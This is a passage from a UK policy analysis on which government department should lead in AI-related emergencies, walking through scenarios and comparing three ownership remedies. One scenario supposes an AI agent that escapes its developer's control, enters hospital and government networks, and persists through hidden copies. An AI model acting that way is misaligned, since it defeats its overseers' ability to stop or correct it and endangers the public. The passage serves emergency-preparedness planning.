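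At 3 p.m. the reason for treating the intrusions as a crime or an attack largely disappears. The Home Office could still investigate the company, but that would not remove the agent from a hospital. The fallback rule now applies, so the Cabinet Office is the interim lead and the Cabinet Secretary is the senior official in charge.

The Prime Minister then has at least four departments to consider. DCMS is responsible for cyber policy, the Home Office is responsible for policing, and the Foreign Office would have to approach the government of the country where the servers are. But the Cabinet Office has the best claim under the usual test, because it is responsible for AI policy and AISI. Its officials would be advising the Prime Minister on whether to choose their own department. That might save time, since the interim lead could carry on, but the Prime Minister would have no advice from a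 department with a different interest.

It is less certain that ministers would meet as early as 6 p.m. Most of the signs for opening COBR concern damage, such as disrupted services and effects across the country, and an agent that had entered many systems but broken none would show few of them. But the event would be rare and unlike anything in existing plans, which is another sign. The Amber Book's definition of an emergency also covers situations that have not yet caused serious damage but may, and officials should open COBR if they are in doubt. A cautious official would therefore call the meeting, but one who saw only three minor intrusions on a Saturday could defend waiting until Monday.

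COBR would have few means of stopping the agent. The Cabinet Office could coordinate requests for international help with the Foreign Office, and British organisations could disconnect their systems. Ministers could make emergency regulations if the situation threatened serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. But the security ground covers only war and terrorism, so it would not apply to an agent acting without an attacker. Ministers would have to show a threat to welfare or the environment, which would be difficult if the agent had not yet harmed anyone. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the first set would last no more than 30 days. The Cabinet Office would presumably have to draft them until the Prime Minister chose a lead department.

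Because the agent has entered a government network, officials might also doubt the security of the systems they use to discuss it. The Cabinet Office has a plan for moving the crisis team if it cannot use its rooms at 70 Whitehall. The public summary mentions the loss of the "primary response capability" there, but not a situation in which the building is usable and officials don't trust the network.

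The Cabinet Office would take over, as it did during Covid-19, only if the consequences were far worse, for example if the agent disabled hospitals and power supplies together. The more likely difficulty is knowing when the emergency is over. The health department can restore a hospital's computers, but a copy of the agent might survive elsewhere and return a month later. The Amber Book calls an emergency that repeatedly settles and flares up again a rolling crisis. Its example is a series of strikes, but unions announce strikes in advance, and the agent might return without warning. Somebody would have to keep looking for copies without knowing whether any remained, and the list that assigns recovery by type of disruption does not cover that task.

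### A shared model that fails

In one scenario, a supplier updates an AI model that thousands of British organisations use, and the new version makes serious mistakes, though no one has attacked it. Banks' fraud checks block ordinary payments, hospitals' software puts urgent patients in the wrong queue, and a benefits service sends people incorrect instructions.

Each organisation notices its own problem first, and its staff may spend an hour or more looking for a fault in their own software. The failure is harder to recognise than a complete outage because most systems keep running. The health department's operations centre hears about hospital delays, and the Treasury hears about payment problems. The overall pattern might appear first in the press, which the Cabinet Office's watchkeepers follow, or in its National Situation Centre, which combines departments' data during a crisis.

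The leads for the separate effects are fairly clear. The Treasury leads on payments and the health department on hospitals in England. If the mistakes also affect emergency services, the Home Office leads on police and fire, the health department on ambulances and the transport department on the coastguard. The heading above these entries includes "major software failure", so no department could reasonably claim that a faulty model was outside its responsibilities.

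By 11 a.m. the departments are all trying to reach the same supplier. The health department wants hospitals to stop using the model at once, because a wrong answer could kill a patient. The Treasury wants the supplier to restore the previous version without interruption, because switching the model off would also stop the fraud checks. The supplier could perhaps satisfy both, but it needs one reliable account of what is happening in Britain and which services matter most, and each department can speak only for its own sector.

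The lead department for digital resilience failure, one of the new risks in the 2026 register, would be the natural choice to deal with the supplier if officials decided that the failure matched the register's scenario for that risk. The public guide to the register does not name that department. The match is also imperfect, because the published scenario describes services shutting down, including smartphones and other smart devices, whereas the faulty model keeps giving answers.

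COBR would probably open by early afternoon, because the effects cross several sectors and no single department can manage them all. The Cabinet Office would coordinate, and AISI could use its links with developers to bring the supplier into the discussion. The Cabinet Office could take over the response if deaths in hospitals or a wider loss of services made the failure a whole-system emergency.

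If the supplier restores the old version that evening, the lead returns to the separate departments, which deal with delayed patients, blocked accounts and incorrect benefit decisions. Nobody clearly leads on whether essential services should rely on the same model again. The health department might ask hospitals to keep a manual alternative while the Treasury does not ask the same of banks. A department that owned the shared risk could have recorded which services used the model, required them to test updates and agreed a way to reverse a bad one.

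Outsiders have little way of knowing whether officials have done such work. Siân Berry (2026), the MP for Brighton Pavilion, complained in an April letter that secrecy about the government's measures against chronic risks was hampering public debate on the country's digital dependence. She accepted that some details must stay secret but argued that not all of the analysis had to be. She was mainly concerned about interference by foreign states, but a hospital choosing an AI supplier similarly needs to know what the government would do if that supplier failed.

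### What a lead chosen on the day would lack

The government could reply that none of these uncertainties would last long, because COBR brings the right people together and the Prime Minister can choose a lead in minutes. The Amber Book also describes crisis framing, in which the Cabinet Office helps decision-makers agree what is happening, what they want to achieve, who leads and which resources they need. This can begin before a slowly developing crisis breaks out, and should happen as early as possible in a sudden one.

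This reply is convincing for the attack on payments and water. The Treasury and Defra know their sectors, have plans and can keep working while ministers decide which has the overall lead. A quick decision about scarce specialists would solve most of the problem. The reply is fairly convincing for the outbreak too, because each possible lead has prepared for its own version of it, and patients would still have doctors after a poor choice on Tuesday evening. The two would still benefit from agreeing beforehand how much evidence should trigger a handover.

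The government's stockpiles, expert teams and other general capabilities, each with its own lead department, would also help whatever the cause. If the escaped agent cut off a town's water, Defra and the water companies could bring in tankers without understanding the agent.

The UK government expects a lead department to bring a plan and a trained official to COBR, and to have watched for early signs of danger with clear criteria for raising the alarm. A department given the lead at 6 p.m. on a Saturday can borrow AISI's experts, but it will be too late to make these preparations or rehearse with the experts.

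In the case of the escaped agent, an owner could have done several useful things in the years before. It could have:

- agreed with leading developers whom to ring in Britain, and how soon, if they lost control of a system
- worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to tell an agent acting alone from one that criminals direct
- asked friendly governments how they would get a server company to disconnect a dangerous system at night
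- decided with hospitals and other services which connections they could safely cut, and for how long
- practised the first day with the people who would have to make those decisions

If no department owns the risk, COBR itself could also meet later. One way the Cabinet Office learns of an emergency is through events reaching a threshold set in a plan. If nobody has written a plan for an escaped agent, there is no such threshold, and an official has to recognise an unfamiliar danger in reports of ordinary intrusions. COBR may decide very quickly which department leads once it meets, but in the fictional case 17 hours have passed by then.

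The Cabinet Office can fill part of this gap without naming a lead department. It produces a classified forecast of civil emergencies for the next six months, follows the most pressing ones over six weeks, and has a team that can run exercises on emerging risks likely to need COBR. If the government's work on incidents involving AI agents, under way by October 2026, has produced a tested plan, the government would handle the fictional Saturday much better than the published rules suggest. But short-term monitoring works best when there is a visible warning, such as a storm forecast or an outbreak abroad, and the agent gives none. Agreements with companies and other countries also take longer than six months to build and have to last through changes of staff, so they suit a permanent owner better than a temporary team.

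The objection to relying on COBR is therefore strong for the escaped agent, weaker for the attack and the outbreak, and in between for the failed model. Departments can prepare separately for a failed model's effects, but somebody also needs to prepare for the shared fault.

### Three remedies compared

One remedy is to give emergencies that AI causes or worsens their own entry on the list, with a single department as owner. A second is to have the Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate prepare for AI emergencies and lead the response from the first hour, without waiting for a dispute. A third is to split ownership by type of harm. The Home Office would own deliberate misuse, sector departments would own AI failures in their sectors, and whichever department housed AISI would own loss of control.

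Since July 2026 that last department has been the Cabinet Office, which is also the most likely choice of named owner. The remedies would still give the work to different people. A named owner would build its plans around AI policy and AISI's research, whereas the COBR Directorate specialises in managing crises of every kind.

| Case | Named AI owner | Cabinet Office from the start | Split by type of harm |
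|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on payments and water | Adds another claim to lead once officials know that AI was involved | Removes the need to choose between the Treasury and Defra | Home Office leads on the attackers; the Treasury and Defra still have equal claims |
| Outbreak | Gives the police and doctors one contact for the AI company, but may confuse the lead | Keeps one lead while the cause is uncertain | Lead still depends on the cause |
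| Escaped agent | Provides a plan, contacts and a trained leader | Provides authority at once, but relies on AISI for the technical plan | Provides an owner, perhaps after a handover from the Home Office |
| Failed model | Gives one department the task of dealing with the supplier | Brings the sectors together sooner, but relies on AISI's links with the supplier | Leaves the shared fault without an owner unless the split includes it |

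Naming one owner for everything involving AI would be a serious practical problem, because officials often cannot tell at the start whether an attacker has used AI. Three days after the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham could give only a provisional view on this. If the lead had depended on the answer, it might have changed mid-response, or the wrong department might have held it throughout. The same problem would arise in the attack on payments and water, where the victims would need help with their banks and pumps whether or not the attackers had used AI.

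Leadership from the Cabinet Office avoids that problem if it applies to any emergency with an unclear or shared cause, whether or not it involves AI. It would save the most time in the attack on payments and water. In the outbreak, the health department and the Home Office would avoid a handover during the most confusing hours, although the police would still need control of their investigation. Its weakness is in preparation, because a general crisis team busy with floods and heatwaves might keep postponing its exercise on an escaped AI agent.

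Splitting ownership by harm fits the departments' existing skills best. The Home Office already deals with criminals, and responsibility for hospitals would stay where it is. This option also costs the least, since most of the owners are in place. But the categories are harder to apply in a real emergency than on paper. The escaped agent first looks like a criminal attack, so the Home Office might start with a plan for catching people. The failed model could be left without an owner, because each department would see only a failure in its own sector.

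A narrower combination would probably work better than any of the three alone. The government could name an owner only for loss of control and for the failure of a model that several sectors share, where existing plans are least useful. The Home Office and the sector departments would keep responsibility for crime, terrorism and disruption to services, even where AI had played a part. If two departments had equal claims or the cause was in doubt, the Cabinet Office would lead from the first hour and hand over once the facts were clear.

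Under this arrangement, Defra and the Treasury would begin as they do now, and the Cabinet Office would decide by mid-morning which of them should lead. The Cabinet Office would also lead the response to the outbreak from Tuesday evening until investigators were reasonably sure of the cause. The developer of the escaped agent could ring a British number at 1 a.m., and the supplier of the failed model would hear from one department instead of six.

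The combination would not need an Act of Parliament, because the Cabinet Office can designate lead departments in advance. The owner still could not make a foreign company shut down a model. That would take new law or an international agreement, and the owner would at least have a reason to ask for either before it was needed.
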